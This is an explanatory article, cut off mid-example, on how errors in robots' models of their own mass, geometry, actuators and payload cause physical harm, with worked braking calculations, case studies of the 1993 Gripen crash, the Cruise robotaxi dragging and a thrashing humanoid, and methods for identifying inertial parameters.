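# When a machine misjudges its own body: errors in robots' body models and the physical harm they cause

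## What a body model contains and how it can be wrong

A robot's body model is its representation of its own shape, mass, motors and limits, which its software uses to predict what a command will do. Many papers use the term "self-model" instead. On a factory arm, the body model is usually a set of equations and numbers that engineers took from the design drawings. On some newer machines, it is a neural network that learned from the robot's own movements. A body model describes one embodiment, meaning the particular physical body that the software controls. If a technician moves the software to another arm, or fits a heavier gripper to the same one, the old body model no longer matches the robot's body.

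The self-model gap is the difference between what the body model predicts an action will do and what the action does. It is separate from errors in perception, so a robot that locates a person to the millimetre can still hit them only because its body model has the wrong weight for its arm.

### An arm heavier than its model

Suppose a robot arm is swinging horizontally at 1.5 m/s. Its sensors correctly detect a person 30 cm ahead of the gripper, and the controller brakes. The motors can apply at most 50 N of braking force. The body model lists the moving mass as 5 kg, but it is actually 20 kg, perhaps because someone fitted a heavy tool without updating the model.

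If the arm is a single point mass, its stopping distance is

d = m v² / (2F)

With 5 kg, the calculated stopping distance is 11 cm, so the plan has the arm stopping 19 cm short of the person. With 20 kg, the stopping distance is 45 cm, but only 30 cm is available. The arm starts with 22.5 J of kinetic energy, the brakes remove 15 J over the 30 cm, and the arm reaches the person with the remaining 7.5 J, moving at about 0.87 m/s. How badly that hurts depends on which part of the person it hits and whether they can move away.

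Stopping distance grows in proportion to mass, so a fourfold error in mass produces a fourfold error in stopping distance. But the plan left enough margin that an arm with a true mass of up to about 13 kg would have stopped within the 30 cm, as would the 20 kg arm if it had been moving at 1.2 m/s. An error in a body model does no harm until it exceeds the margin, and a machine can work for a long time before that happens.

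The example is much simplified. A real arm is a chain of links, and its effective mass (the mass a person would feel if a given point of the robot struck them) changes with posture and direction. Its motors produce torques at the joints rather than a force at the gripper. *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (2023) gives the torque limits for the Franka Emika Panda, a common research arm, as 87 Nm for the first four joints and 12 Nm for the last three. A 12 Nm joint acting 24 cm from its axis delivers 50 N, so the example's figure is at least plausible. The example also leaves out friction, which would help the arm stop, and delay, which would make things worse. It assumes that the person stands still and that the arm turns about a vertical axis, so that its bearings carry its weight. If the motors had to hold up an extra 15 kg,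 the arm would sag or draw extra current before it began the movement.

Speed feedback is probably why nobody noticed the error earlier. The controller measures the arm's speed many times a second and changes the motor force whenever the speed departs from the plan. If the plan in ordinary work is to slow the arm at 2 m/s², the body model, which assumes a 5 kg arm, predicts a force of 10 N, but the real arm needs 40 N. The arm slows too little at first, the speed error grows, and the feedback loop raises the force until the motion roughly matches the plan. The arm then appears to move as it should, and the only sign of the error is a motor force four times what the body model predicts.

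This works up to a deceleration of 2.5 m/s², where the 20 kg arm uses all 50 N. The emergency stop in the example assumes 10 m/s², which would take 200 N. The feedback loop calls for more force, but the motors can't supply it. A robot like this can therefore pass every test that involves only gentle stops and still fail the first time it has to stop hard.

Robots can tolerate small errors in their body models. In a hardware test in *Serving Time* (2023), a Kinova arm carried a loose cup of metal nuts on a tray past randomly placed obstacles, even though the inertia differed from the nominal value by 4.73%. By comparison, the error for the heavy arm is 300%. *Safety filtering of robotic manipulation under environment uncertainty* (2025) considers two risks when a robot holds a box of uncertain mass: the box may slip, or it may be too heavy for the actuators to carry out the command. To address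 the second risk, the method directly tracks how close each working joint is to its torque limit.

Some motion planners rely on predicted braking. In *Reachable Sets for Safe, Real-Time Manipulator Trajectory Design*, Holmes, Kousik and colleagues (2020) built a planner in which every candidate motion ends by braking the arm to a stop. The framework in *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) lets the arm continue only after checking that the intended motion and the braking that would follow it stay clear of the person. Both methods depend on the arm braking as predicted, within whatever error the planner allows for. In simulations of a two-link arm avoiding an obstacle, *Safe Adaptation with Multiplicative Uncertainties Using Robust Safe Set Algorithm* (2019) found that safety controllers that assumed the estimated dynamics were correct performed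 better or worse depending on how wrong the estimates were.

### The parts of a body model, and an error in each

A body model contains much besides mass, most basically geometry. *Body models in humans, animals, and robots* (Hoffmann, 2020) uses the example of the child-sized humanoid iCub, where four numbers per link (two lengths and two angles) fix where each joint sits relative to the one before it. To avoid collisions, the model also needs the outer surface of every link. *LARC* (2026) describes an arm reaching into a shelf, where the gripper passes through the opening while the elbow nears the shelf edge. If the model's forearm were a few centimetres too slim, a collision check would pass that motion as safe.

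Size errors arise easily. As Chen, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2021) point out in *Full-Body Visual Self-Modeling of Robot Morphologies*, the engineers' drawings may not match the robot as built, and wear, damage and repair can widen the mismatch. Such errors are also easy to miss. *Analytic Robot Self-Model* (2026) compared two learned geometric models on picking up a ball and putting it down. The model tied to metric measurements was off by an average of 2.78 mm at the grasp and 3.21 mm at the placement, while the model that learned from images was off by 13.18 mm and 19.16 mm. With the same correction at the release point, both completed all 50 trials, so their success rates would not have revealed the difference. An error of 19 mm might matter if the robot were handling a hand instead of a ball. Size errors can also come from training. In *Cross-Embodiment Motion Planning by Coupling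 Body-Agnostic World Model with Differentiable Ego-Dynamics* (2026), a planner was tested on a mobile robot longer than any it had trained on, and most of its failures were collisions. A rival method that explicitly checked the robot's outline did better.

A body model also contains inertial parameters. *Physically-Consistent Parameter Identification of Robots in Contact* (2024) lists ten for each rigid body: the mass, three numbers for the centre of mass, and six for the resistance to rotation about different axes. A seven-link arm therefore has seventy. The heavy arm's model has an error in the mass.

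Overestimating an arm's weight is safe when calculating stopping distance, but the controller also uses that estimate to set how hard the motors push against gravity. In simulations in *Safe Active Dynamics Learning and Control* (2020), an arm lighter than expected began by rising, because the controller was compensating for weight the arm didn't have. An arm that rises this way could hit someone whose face is above the gripper.

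A body model can also lack the inertial part. The humanoid in *Proprioceptive-visual correspondence enables self-other distinction in humanoid robots* (2026) learned a three-dimensional model of its own body, which the researchers used to plan reaching and collision avoidance. The model described the body's shape but not its physics, and the robot needed external support when it copied a person's whole-body movements.

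Actuators are the parts that turn a command into force or motion, such as motors, brakes and hydraulic cylinders. According to *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025), a review of why behaviour that works in simulation fails on hardware, most simulators treat a motor as delivering torque instantly and in proportion to the command. Real motors lag, and they have dead zones, where a small command does nothing, and backlash, where the gears turn a little before they engage. *Actuator Reality Shaping for Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real Robot Learning* (2026) describes what the instant-torque assumption leaves out, including the inertia of the motor's rotor, friction that changes with speed, and the outside load.

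Delay alone can use up a safety margin. The manufacturer of the Panda arm limits how fast its joint torques may change to 1000 Nm per second, so a joint with an 87 Nm limit takes 87 milliseconds to go from zero to full torque. A gripper moving at 1.5 m/s can travel up to 13 cm in that time, which is more than the heavy arm's entire predicted stopping distance of 11 cm.

A wrong friction value causes errors that build up more slowly. In one test in *ε-WM* (2026), the joint friction of a UR5e, a common six-joint arm, dropped by 62%. A comparison model's predictions of the arm's link positions were then off by an average of 9.0 cm after 20 time steps and 23.7 cm after 40. The paper's own model, designed to adapt to such changes, was off by 3.0 and 6.5 cm.

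The limits in a body model include joint ranges, top speeds and the point where each motor saturates, meaning it can deliver no more torque. These figures come from a data sheet, but on a mobile robot the real limits change. Aljalbout and colleagues note that the torque a motor can deliver scales with battery voltage, which sags under load and varies with the battery's temperature and age. Simulators rarely model any of this, and they also leave out the hard caps on current that protect motor drivers. If the arm in the example really did weigh 5 kg, but a weak battery left it 25 N of braking force instead of 50, it would stop in 22.5 cm instead of 11.

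Then there is whatever the robot is holding. Lou, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Know Your Body*, give the case of a robot writing with a pen. The robot receives commands for the position and orientation of its wrist, and the writing happens at the pen tip. The software therefore needs the offset between the two:

tip position = wrist position + (wrist orientation × offset)

If the pen tip is 2 cm further out than the offset in the body model, every stroke is 2 cm off, even if the robot sees well and knows the shapes of the letters. Each new grip changes this offset but not the geometry of the fingers, so Lou and colleagues store the two separately, and a regrasp invalidates only the offset. A tool also adds weight. Robot engineers call everything the robot carries at its end, including the tool, the payload, and an error in the modelled payload makes both the geometry and the inertial parameters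 wrong.

The last part is the current position of the limbs. Hoffmann, Marques and colleagues (2010), in *Body Schema in Robotics*, distinguish a long-term model of limb sizes from a short-term model of limb positions, in both animals and robots. A robot calculates its short-term model from the measured joint angles and the fixed geometry, which is called forward kinematics. If the shoulder sensor is off by one degree, the hand of a metre-long arm is 17 mm from its calculated position.

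Flexible joints add a further error. *Robot Collisions* (Haddadin, De Luca and Albu-Schäffer, 2017) uses two sets of coordinates for robots with such joints, one for the motors and one for the links, because the transmission between them twists under load. A robot that measures only its motor angles will miscalculate the position of its arm, and the error will grow with the load.

### Where the errors enter the motion

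One equation ties most of these parts together. In the form that Haddadin and colleagues use for an arm with rigid joints, it reads:

M(q)q″ + C(q, q′)q′ + g(q) + friction = motor torque + contact torque

Here q is the list of joint angles, q′ their speeds and q″ their accelerations. The equation has one line for each joint.

The first term, M(q)q″, is the torque needed to speed the links up or slow them down. M is like the mass of a single object, except that it depends on posture. The shoulder needs more torque to swing a stretched arm than a folded one. The second term covers the torques that moving links exert on each other, as when a fast-turning elbow jerks the shoulder. The third, g(q), is the torque needed to hold the arm up against gravity, even when the arm is still. The friction term accounts for torque lost in the joints.

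On the right-hand side, the motor torque is the motor current times a conversion factor. Haddadin and colleagues assume that this factor is known and that the motors deliver the commanded torque. Delay, saturation and falling battery voltage all make the delivered torque differ from the commanded torque. The contact torque is the torque produced when an object or person touches the robot.

In the braking example, nearly all of this drops out. M is 20 kg and the motors supply 50 N against the motion, so the deceleration is 50 N divided by 20 kg, or 2.5 m/s². In a full arm, the same wrong mass affects all of the first three terms. It has an effect at rest through gravity, in steady motion through the second term, and under hard braking through the first.

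How much each term matters varies. For a leg of the MIT Cheetah 3, a four-legged robot, *Linear Matrix Inequalities for Physically-Consistent Inertial Parameter Identification* (2017) divided the motor torque into shares due to the links' inertia, the motors' rotors and friction. Which share was largest depended on the joint and the motion. A robot can therefore match its model closely on one movement and poorly on another. Slow calibration moves mostly test gravity and friction, and barely test M, the term that matters most in an emergency stop.

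### Three other causes of harm

Robots also hurt people for reasons that have nothing to do with their bodies, and the remedies differ.

A robot can be wrong about its surroundings as well as its body. If the camera had missed the person, an exact figure for the arm's mass would not have helped. Researchers who move trained controllers from simulation to hardware already separate these two kinds of error. *Closing the Reality Gap* (2026), on robot hands, lists perception errors such as bad camera calibration separately from unmodelled motor behaviour, which makes the same command exert a different force. Aljalbout and colleagues define the distinction mathematically, with a perception gap between simulated and real sensor readings of the same state, and a dynamics gap between what happens next in simulation and in reality after the same command in the same state. The self-model gap is close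 to the dynamics gap, but it covers only the robot's own body and applies to any body model, simulated or not.

Many systems correct their model of the surroundings but not their model of the robot's body. *D-World* (2026) describes a robot that builds a simulated copy of an unfamiliar scene and keeps revising the sizes, masses and friction of the objects in it. The designers supply the robot's kinematic model, and they acknowledge that the simulated response can differ from the hardware's. Such a system could wrongly revise its model of a table to account for an error in its model of the arm.

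A robot can also have a wrong goal. If its program sends the gripper through the spot where a person is standing, a more accurate body model won't prevent the collision. *Residual Risks*, Schneider Electric's safety notice for its industrial drives, lists body-model errors alongside other faults. Its sources of hazardous movement include missing or incorrect calibration of the drive, wiring errors, errors in the application program, faulty components and errors in measured values. Calibration is a body-model problem, and a bad measurement of the machine's own position often is too, but a mistake in the program may have nothing to do with the body.

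An accurate body model can also become wrong the moment a part breaks, for example if a brake snaps in mid-swing. In the lecture notes *Detection and isolation of robot actuation faults (and collisions)*, De Luca treats a fault as something that upsets a physical or functional component of the system, and separates detecting that a fault has occurred from identifying which fault it is.

Body-model errors can overlap with map errors and breakages. A box on the table belongs to the map, but once the gripper lifts it, it also belongs to the body. *Safe Robotic Grasping* (2017) notes that holding an object changes the arm's dynamics and the force of any collision. A robot could have the box's weight exactly right in its model of the scene but never add it to its model of the arm, repeating the error in the braking example. Similarly, a seized joint is a breakage, but if the software keeps using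 the old model, every later command is also affected by a self-model gap. Slow wear may involve no distinct breakage, only friction and backlash that drift away from the values in the model.

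## Accidents in which a machine misjudged its own body

An accident counts as a body-model accident if a correct body model would have prevented the harm, assuming the machine had the same information about its surroundings, including any mistakes. The braking example meets this test because a controller using the correct mass could have slowed the arm down earlier.

A machine misjudges its own body when the body model its control software acts on is wrong. If the software issues commands as though a motor had no speed limit, its model is wrong even if the engineers know the limit. An accident can also have several stages with different causes, so whether the machine misjudged its body needs a separate answer for each stage.

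By this test, the 1993 crash of a Swedish fighter jet was a body-model accident, and an earlier crash of the same type of jet probably was too. A correct body model would probably not have prevented the harm in 2023, when a Cruise robotaxi dragged a woman along a San Francisco street, although the case looks similar because the car's own wheel signals were abnormal. A humanoid robot that thrashed on its tether in 2025 is harder to classify.

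### The Gripen crashes

The JAS 39 Gripen is aerodynamically unstable, so a computer must constantly adjust its control surfaces, the hinged panels that steer it. Signals from the pilot's stick go to the same computer. The pilot's commands and the stabilising corrections therefore move the same surfaces, which can turn only at a limited speed.

A made-up example shows why that speed limit matters. A control surface can turn at up to 50° per second, and the pilot calls for 20°. After 0.3 seconds the surface has reached 15°, and the pilot, now wanting to stop the movement, calls for 20° the other way. The surface takes another 0.3 seconds to return to zero, and until then it keeps driving the movement the pilot is trying to stop. Pilots naturally react with a bigger correction, which takes even longer to carry out. Engineers call the resulting swings a pilot-induced oscillation, although the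 pilot may be doing nothing unusual.

The accident happened over central Stockholm on 8 August 1993, during a display at the Water Festival. *Rapport ML 1993:3* (1993), the official Swedish investigation by Statens haverikommission, begins its reconstruction with a slow left turn at about 300 km/h. The Gripen was flying at an average angle of attack (the angle between its long axis and the oncoming air) of 21.7°. Above 20°, the software switches off a function that automatically balances the aircraft in roll. This Gripen's weight was unevenly distributed and it tended to roll left, so the pilot had to hold the stick 2° to the right throughout the turn.

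To level out, he moved the stick to the right by about as much as he had in rehearsal. But the stick started 2° further over, so it briefly reached the maximum command, and the aircraft's roll acceleration was about 25% higher than in rehearsal. The aircraft rolled past level. He corrected to the left and forwards, the control surfaces began moving at their top speed, and the delay between stick and response grew. He then pulled the stick back hard at the same time as the stabilising software commanded the nose up. The nose rose so fast that the control surfaces could no longer stop it, even with the stick fully forward.

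The aircraft was out of control about 2.5 seconds after the pilot began to level out, and he ejected less than four seconds later. A warning about the control system appeared in the cockpit too late for him to act on it. The Gripen fell onto a cycle path on the island of Långholmen and caught fire. The pilot was unhurt. About fifteen people reported injuries, most fairly minor, but one woman spent about three weeks in hospital with burns to her face, forearms and hands.

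The investigators found no outside disturbance that contributed to the crash, and the aircraft worked as designed apart from a failed map display, which played no part. They attributed the crash to an imbalance in the control system, which let the pilot give commands faster than the control surfaces could carry them out. Software that accounted for the surfaces' top speed could have scaled those commands down. Statens haverikommission says such filtering is possible, but that the difficulty is making the system safe while keeping enough performance.

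This was a body-model accident even though the relevant facts were known. The developers had found that this version of the software could let the aircraft pitch up into a stall. They judged the margin sufficient because they assumed no pilot would fly in a way that used it up, and they left the behaviour out of the pilots' manual. They had also thoroughly studied the control surfaces' speed limit for landings, where it clearly made oscillations more likely, but had not studied it enough for the rest of the flight range. The pilot could not easily feel the limit either. Critics of the stick told the investigators that it gave little sense of how close it was to its maximum and did nothing to prevent large, fast movements.

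This production Gripen was also considerably lighter than the test aircraft, which made it more sensitive in pitch. Its stick needed less force and could command a faster roll. The investigators couldn't separate the effects of these differences but concluded that together they had contributed to the accident. Nobody had clearly specified how far an aircraft could differ from the tested configuration before it needed further testing.

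The pilot contributed to this crash by breaking the display limits. He was supposed to stay at or below 20° and above 300 m, but he was at 21.7° and as low as 230 m. Below 20° the automatic balancing would have stayed on, and he wouldn't have started with the stick off centre. The test doesn't require the body model to be the only cause, however. Simulations after the accident showed that the aircraft could stall in the same way at angles well below 20°, and every JAS 39 had the same flaw, so another pilot could have encountered it even if this one had kept to his limits.

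It had probably already caused one crash. In February 1989 the same pilot, Lars Rådeström, crashed the first Gripen prototype on landing. He survived with a broken arm, and a cameraman beside the runway narrowly escaped. According to Aeroseum's *The Gripen*, a history of the aircraft from a Swedish aviation museum, investigators found that the pilot and the flight control system had ended up working against each other. Statens haverikommission attributes both crashes to deficiencies in the control system. The cause is less clear in 1989 than in 1993 because the wind was very gusty, but a control system that ends up working against its pilot has probably misjudged what the aircraft will do.

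### The Cruise robotaxi

At about 9:30 pm on 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a woman on a crossing in San Francisco and threw her into the next lane, in front of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her, ran over her and stopped. It then drove on with her underneath, dragging her about 6 m. Cruise (2024) filed reports from two outside investigations with a California regulator, one by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and one by the engineering consultancy Exponent.

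The initial collision had little to do with the car's body. Exponent found that the car had accurately detected, classified and tracked both the woman and the Nissan, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). That was true for most of the approach, but in the timeline Koopman (2024) pieced together from the two investigations in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, the tracking dropped out two seconds before the car hit her and returned only intermittently. The software also did not account for the possibility that the Nissan might hit her, although the paths it had predicted for them were consistent with a collision.

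She landed in the car's lane 0.78 seconds before the impact, when the car was 6.55 m away and travelling at about 30 km/h. Exponent calculated that this was also the last moment at which a braking request could have prevented contact, given the delay in the brakes. The software requested braking 0.25 seconds before contact. The brakes had barely begun to act by the time the car hit her, so it had slowed by less than 1 km/h. Its average deceleration between the request and contact was about 0.1 g, compared with a later peak of 1.17 g.

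Exponent blames the software's failure to anticipate that the woman might enter the lane. It doesn't suggest that the software underestimated the brakes' delay, which would have been a body-model error. It also concludes that a human driver would probably have hit her.

The dragging is harder to judge. The car was designed to make an emergency stop and stay there after some collisions, and to pull over after others. According to passages quoted in The Autopian's *Internal Report Shows Cruise Didn't Think Its Robotaxi Dragging A Pedestrian* (2024), the lidars (laser scanners) that fed the collision detection system detected only the woman's raised leg just before the impact. The system placed her beside the car instead of in front of it and classified the crash as a side impact, after which the car was designed to pull over.

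The car was already in the outermost lane, where a pullover should have ended, but its map mislabelled the edge of the lane, so the software didn't accept the spot. The car moved off a twentieth of a second after stopping.

The movement of the car's wheels showed that something was wrong. The left front wheel ran over the woman 0.23 seconds after the first contact, triggering the anti-lock brakes. At 3.8 seconds, the traction control activated because her body was resisting the car's motion. Meanwhile, the left rear wheel's rotation had fallen out of step with the others, and at 5.8 seconds the mismatch put the car into a degraded state that made it stop. It came to rest at 8.8 seconds.

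The Autopian quotes Quinn Emanuel's explanation that the diagnostic had indicated a failed wheel speed sensor. The software mistook the effect of a person under the car for a broken part. A robot makes the opposite error when it revises its model of a table to account for an error in its arm. The misdiagnosis shortened the dragging rather than causing it, since the pullover could otherwise have continued for up to 30 m.

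Even with perfect figures for its mass, tyres, motors and brakes, the car would still have placed the woman at its side, used the same faulty map and pulled over, though it might have done so slightly more smoothly. By the test, the dragging resulted mainly from the car's errors about its surroundings, combined with a rule that made it drive on after a crash it had misjudged.

The proposed repairs also targeted perception and that rule. The day after the accident, Cruise's engineering and safety teams asked whether to ground the fleet until the cars could better detect people underneath them. Senior executives decided against it. In November, Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, quoted Cruise's description of the defect, according to which the collision detection system could make a car pull over when it should have stayed where it was.

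There is still a case for calling this a body-model accident. A good body model predicts how the wheels should turn when nothing is in their way, and here they turned differently. The car moved for about seven seconds after its first stop, about five of them after the traction control event. If the software had stopped the car at that point, the woman would have been dragged a shorter distance. If it had treated the earlier anti-lock braking event as a sign that something was wrong, the car might not have moved off at all.

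Anti-lock brakes and traction control also activate on slippery roads, so their activation would not have proved that a person was under the car. The software did eventually detect that a wheel was behaving abnormally, but it misidentified the cause. To infer that a pedestrian was trapped, it also had to connect the wheel signal with the collision a few seconds earlier, which requires a better model of the surroundings as well as of the body. A more accurate body model might have shortened the dragging, but there is little reason to think it would have prevented it.

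Koopman points out that the car's bodywork hid much of the woman from its lidars, which contributed to the error about where she was. These blind spots are arguably also a fact about the car's body, because its shape determines which areas its sensors can't see. If the software had treated the area in front of the bumper as hidden, it might have recorded her position as unknown, and a cautious program would then have kept the car stopped. It's hard to tell from outside whether Cruise's software tracked the car's blind spots, because Exponent's public analysis is redacted to protect confidential business information.

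Koopman argues that the car had enough recent evidence of a struck pedestrian that it should at least have needed a remote operator's permission before moving again. This remedy doesn't require a better body model. Exponent compared the car with an alert human driver, who it said would have noticed an impact of some sort and would not have driven on without investigating. A driver could do this without knowing the car's mass or even being sure that someone was underneath.

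### The thrashing humanoid

A video that spread in 2025 shows a Unitree H1, a humanoid robot about 1.8 m tall and weighing 47 kg, flailing its arms and legs while attached to a small crane. According to Dynamic Business, the robot knocked over equipment and sent boxes across the room before the crane came down. Cix Liv, who posted the video, was developing a way for people to control fighting robots with virtual reality headsets. He said he hoped the video would help him pay for repairs.

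VnExpress' *'Fighter' humanoid robot thrashes violently, sparking safety fears* quotes him as explaining that "we ran a full body policy while the feet weren't touching the ground." A full body policy is a trained function that turns observations into commands for the whole body at once.

Liv didn't explain the mechanics, but they are fairly easy to guess. When a standing robot pushes with one leg, the floor pushes back, and that force moves its torso. When a hanging robot makes the same movement, the leg swings through the air and the torso twists the other way. If the policy was issuing commands to correct the robot's balance, the correction would have failed. The policy would then have issued another, perhaps stronger, and each one would have swung the limbs and the crane further. The force of the floor on the feet corresponds to the contact torque in the equation of motion for a robot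 arm. The policy was probably still issuing commands that relied on that force.

Whether this was a body-model error depends on where the body ends. The floor is part of the surroundings, and exact figures for the robot's limbs and motors wouldn't have helped a policy that behaved as if the robot were standing. On that view, the robot was wrong about its situation, and the person who started the policy made the mistake. Liv blamed human error. But the self-model gap was very large, because the policy's commands had very different effects from usual. It seems a machine can have a large gap even when its figures for its own body are right, if those figures predict its motion only while it stands on the ground.

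The second reading suggests a simple precaution, which is to confirm that the feet are carrying weight before a balancing policy starts. It also shows that trained policies can depend on conditions nobody has written down, and an operator may discover such a condition only when it isn't met.

The evidence is much thinner than for the other two machines: a video and one sentence from the person running the robot, with no published log or outside investigation to support it. VnExpress mentions another H1 that thrashed while hanging from a crane in a Chinese factory in May 2025, startling the engineers nearby. The resemblance is suggestive, but a software crash or a bad sensor could produce much the same footage. Both robots were hanging, which makes cutting the power less of a problem than it is with a standing humanoid.

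### How common such accidents are

Nobody knows what share of robot injuries comes from body-model errors. Estimating it would require accident records that list this cause separately, and the three machines here show why the cause is difficult to identify. An investigator has to know what the sensors detected, what the software predicted the machine would do, and what the machine did. If a factory records only that an arm struck a worker, the cause could have been a wrong payload setting, a faulty program or a sensor that failed to detect the worker.

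This information may be hard to recover even from a well-equipped machine. The Gripen's crash-protected memory covered the whole accident, but Statens haverikommission describes reading it as slow and risky, with some data appearing in reverse order or with the wrong times. The investigators also found that it lacked some useful measurements. Exponent spent several days examining the Cruise car's recorded data frame by frame and still considered the accident too complex to assign a single root cause. Investigators are unlikely to study an ordinary workshop accident as closely.

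The cases are therefore a poor sample. They involve an expensive aircraft that crashed in front of a crowd, a robotaxi under close scrutiny from regulators, and a robot whose owner wanted his video to go viral. None involved a factory arm with a wrong payload setting, though that is one of the simplest body-model errors to make.

Even complete accident records would omit every error that stayed within its safety margin. The Gripen pilot had flown about 50 displays in that type of aircraft before this one, and each must have seemed to support the developers' belief that the margin was sufficient.

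## The case for measuring the body and bounding the error

Control engineers write a robot's body model as equations and estimate the numbers in them from the machine's own movements. Researchers in formal methods, who use mathematical proof to establish what a system can do, then calculate how far the model's predictions can differ from the machine's behaviour, and use the result to set the safety margin. The Gripen's margin, by contrast, rested partly on an assumption about pilots.

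Design data alone are often too poor to give an accurate model of a robot's body. An, Atkeson and Hollerbach (1986) write in *Estimation of Inertial Parameters of Rigid Body Links of Manipulators* that even the manufacturers of robot arms typically don't know accurate values for the inertial parameters. Engineers can calculate them from computer drawings, but the parts have complicated shapes and the calculation involves approximations. An and colleagues instead estimated the parameters from the motor torques and movements of a working arm, a method engineers call identification.

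### Identifying one joint

A motor slowly raising a single-jointed arm, like a rod hinged at one end, at a constant speed might supply 23.5 Nm as the arm passes through the horizontal, and 15.7 Nm as it passes through the same position on the way down at the same speed. Gravity pulls the arm down both times, but friction opposes the motion, so the motor must overcome friction on the way up and gets help from it on the way down. Gravity therefore accounts for the average of the two readings, 19.6 Nm, and friction for half the difference, 3.9 Nm.

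The gravity torque is the arm's mass times the distance from the hinge to its centre of mass times g (9.81 m/s²). Dividing the torque of 19.6 N m by g gives 2.0 kg m for the mass times the distance. A 4 kg arm with its centre of mass 50 cm from the hinge would produce this torque, and so would a 5 kg arm with its centre of mass 40 cm away.

To find the arm's inertia, its resistance to rotation, the engineer repeats the upward swing with the arm accelerating at 3 rad/s². If the motor now supplies 27.5 Nm at the horizontal, the extra 4.0 Nm produces the acceleration, and the inertia is 4.0 / 3, or 1.33 kg m².

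All three measurements fit one equation:

torque = inertia × acceleration + (mass × distance) × g × cos(angle) + friction × direction

The angle is measured from the horizontal, and the direction is +1 going up and −1 going down. Each unknown appears once, multiplied by something the engineer can measure or calculate, so the torque is linear in the unknowns. Engineers write this as

torque = Y × parameters

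where Y holds the measured movement. Every reading adds another equation, so a few seconds of motion can supply hundreds of equations for three unknowns. Because the readings are noisy, no set of parameters satisfies all of them exactly. The usual method, least squares, picks the parameters that minimise the sum of the squared differences between the measured and predicted torques.

The accuracy of the inertia estimate depends heavily on the choice of movement. Suppose the torque reading in the accelerating swing is 0.2 Nm too low. At 3 rad/s², this makes the inertia estimate 5% too low. At 0.1 rad/s², the acceleration accounts for only 0.13 Nm, so the same error gives an inertia of −0.67 kg m². This is physically impossible, because an arm with negative inertia would turn backwards when pushed forwards.

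### Identifying a whole arm

The equation of motion for a whole arm is also linear in the inertial parameters, so the same method works. An and colleagues tried it on an MIT arm with three links and therefore thirty parameters. They took 600 data points from three 1.3-second movements. To convert motor current into torque, they measured the force each motor produced at the end of a lever of known length.

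The data could fix only 15 independent values. The first link turned about a vertical axis, so nine of its ten parameters had no effect on the measured torques. Other parameters affected the torques only in combination, like the mass and distance in the one-joint arm. The estimate for the third link's mass was 1.89 kg, while the computer drawings gave 19.67 kg. The data fixed only certain sums containing that mass, and the fitting procedure had to divide up each sum somehow, so the low estimate doesn't show that the link was light. The parameters that had no effect on the torques don't matter for controlling the arm, though some would if someone mounted it at a different angle.

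Torques calculated from the estimated parameters matched the measured torques more closely than torques calculated from the drawings. One combined inertia was estimated at 15.7 kg m² from the movements and 12.8 kg m² from the drawings.

An and colleagues used their results to criticise other control engineers for designing controllers to withstand large model errors without checking how large the errors were. One group had assumed a 50% error in the mass of each link, which An and colleagues considered unreasonable because their earlier work on loads suggested that identification could estimate a mass to within 1%. The arm in the braking example weighed four times what its body model listed, and even a rough identification would have revealed the error.

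Their arm was unusually well suited to the method. Its motors drove the links directly, without gears, so it had little friction or backlash, and it could accelerate very hard. On other arms, engineers put more effort into choosing the movements. For a surgical robot, *Dynamic Model Identification and Gravity Compensation for the dVRK-Si Patient Side Manipulator* (2026) builds each joint's motion from six sine and cosine pairs that repeat about every 5.6 seconds. An optimiser chooses their sizes so that noise in the readings disturbs the estimates as little as possible. *System Identification under Constraints and Disturbance* (2026) optimises the movements in a similar way, but also requires that the robot's points of contact do not slip.

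A cheap arm may be unable to carry out such movements accurately. In *Reproducible Dynamic Parameter Identification for a Low-Cost Robot Arm*, Oaki, Yamane and colleagues (2026) worked with the CRANE-X7, a seven-joint research arm with coarse position sensors, communication delays and some backlash. They used simple movements of one or two neighbouring joints at a time and cut the number of parameters from 65 to 39. The full model fitted the original recordings slightly better but predicted torques in new movements less accurately, because the extra parameters mostly fitted noise.

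### Estimates that no real body could have

A model can predict torques well and still describe a physically impossible body, so *Physically-Consistent Parameter Identification of Robots in Contact* restricts the estimates. The inertia about every axis must be positive, and no principal moment of inertia may exceed the sum of the other two. Some distribution of mass inside an ellipsoid around the link must also be able to produce the estimated values.

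Such restrictions can narrow the range of a parameter that the torques alone do not determine. The one-joint arm has a mass times distance of 2.0 kg m and an inertia of 1.33 kg m², so it must weigh at least 3 kg. A lighter arm would need its centre of mass so far from the hinge that its inertia would exceed 1.33 kg m².

Oaki and colleagues measured how often ordinary least squares breaks even the basic rule that inertia must be positive. They recorded 40 movements and processed each at four sampling rates, producing 160 estimates. Of these, 93 implied negative inertia in some direction in at least one posture the arm had passed through during the recording. When the researchers rechecked the estimates using rounded values, 69 passed in the recorded postures, but only 30 passed over the arm's whole range. Many of the failures were in postures with the shoulder up and the elbow folded, which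 operators use routinely.

Ordinary accuracy tests would probably miss these faults. In each faulty model's worst posture, the predicted torque for a random acceleration typically differed by only 2.3% to 6.6% from the prediction of the model the researchers finally accepted. For acceleration in the worst direction, it was off by 244% to 637% and had the wrong sign. The researchers calculated, but did not test on the arm, that a common type of controller using such a model would be unstable, with errors growing almost threefold every 3 to 10 milliseconds.

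The remedy was to change the estimate by the smallest amount that made the inertia positive, which did not reduce accuracy on new movements. The corrected model passed a check of 221,875 postures. An earlier version of the study had accepted a model after checking only 7,187 postures, but that model failed at between 248 and 279 postures in the larger check. The final model still has a slightly negative inertia for the last link alone, which the stricter restrictions would reject.

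Oaki and colleagues repeated the identification with one of the movements 26 days later, and the prediction errors of the two resulting models differed by only 1.25%. Some individual parameters changed much more, one of them by 689%, but the movement barely tested those parameters. They conclude that one identification probably remains valid for at least a month if nobody changes the arm. They tested a single arm without a payload, and they warn that adding a payload, replacing an actuator or changing the mounting angle would invalidate the model.

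The torque scale is a weaker point. Oaki and colleagues calculated torque from the commanded current, using a catalogue figure and a correction factor of 1.3 that came with the software, and never checked the result against a force sensor. If the scale is 10% too high, every estimated mass is also 10% too high. This error cancels out when an engineer calculates a stopping distance using the same scale for the motors' maximum torque, but not when the engineer calculates how hard the arm would press on a person.

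### The wrong payload

A payload error is easy to make and easy to calculate. Suppose someone attaches a 5 kg load 0.8 m out from the shoulder of a level arm and doesn't enter it in the software. The load adds a torque of

5 kg × 9.81 m/s² × 0.8 m = 39 Nm

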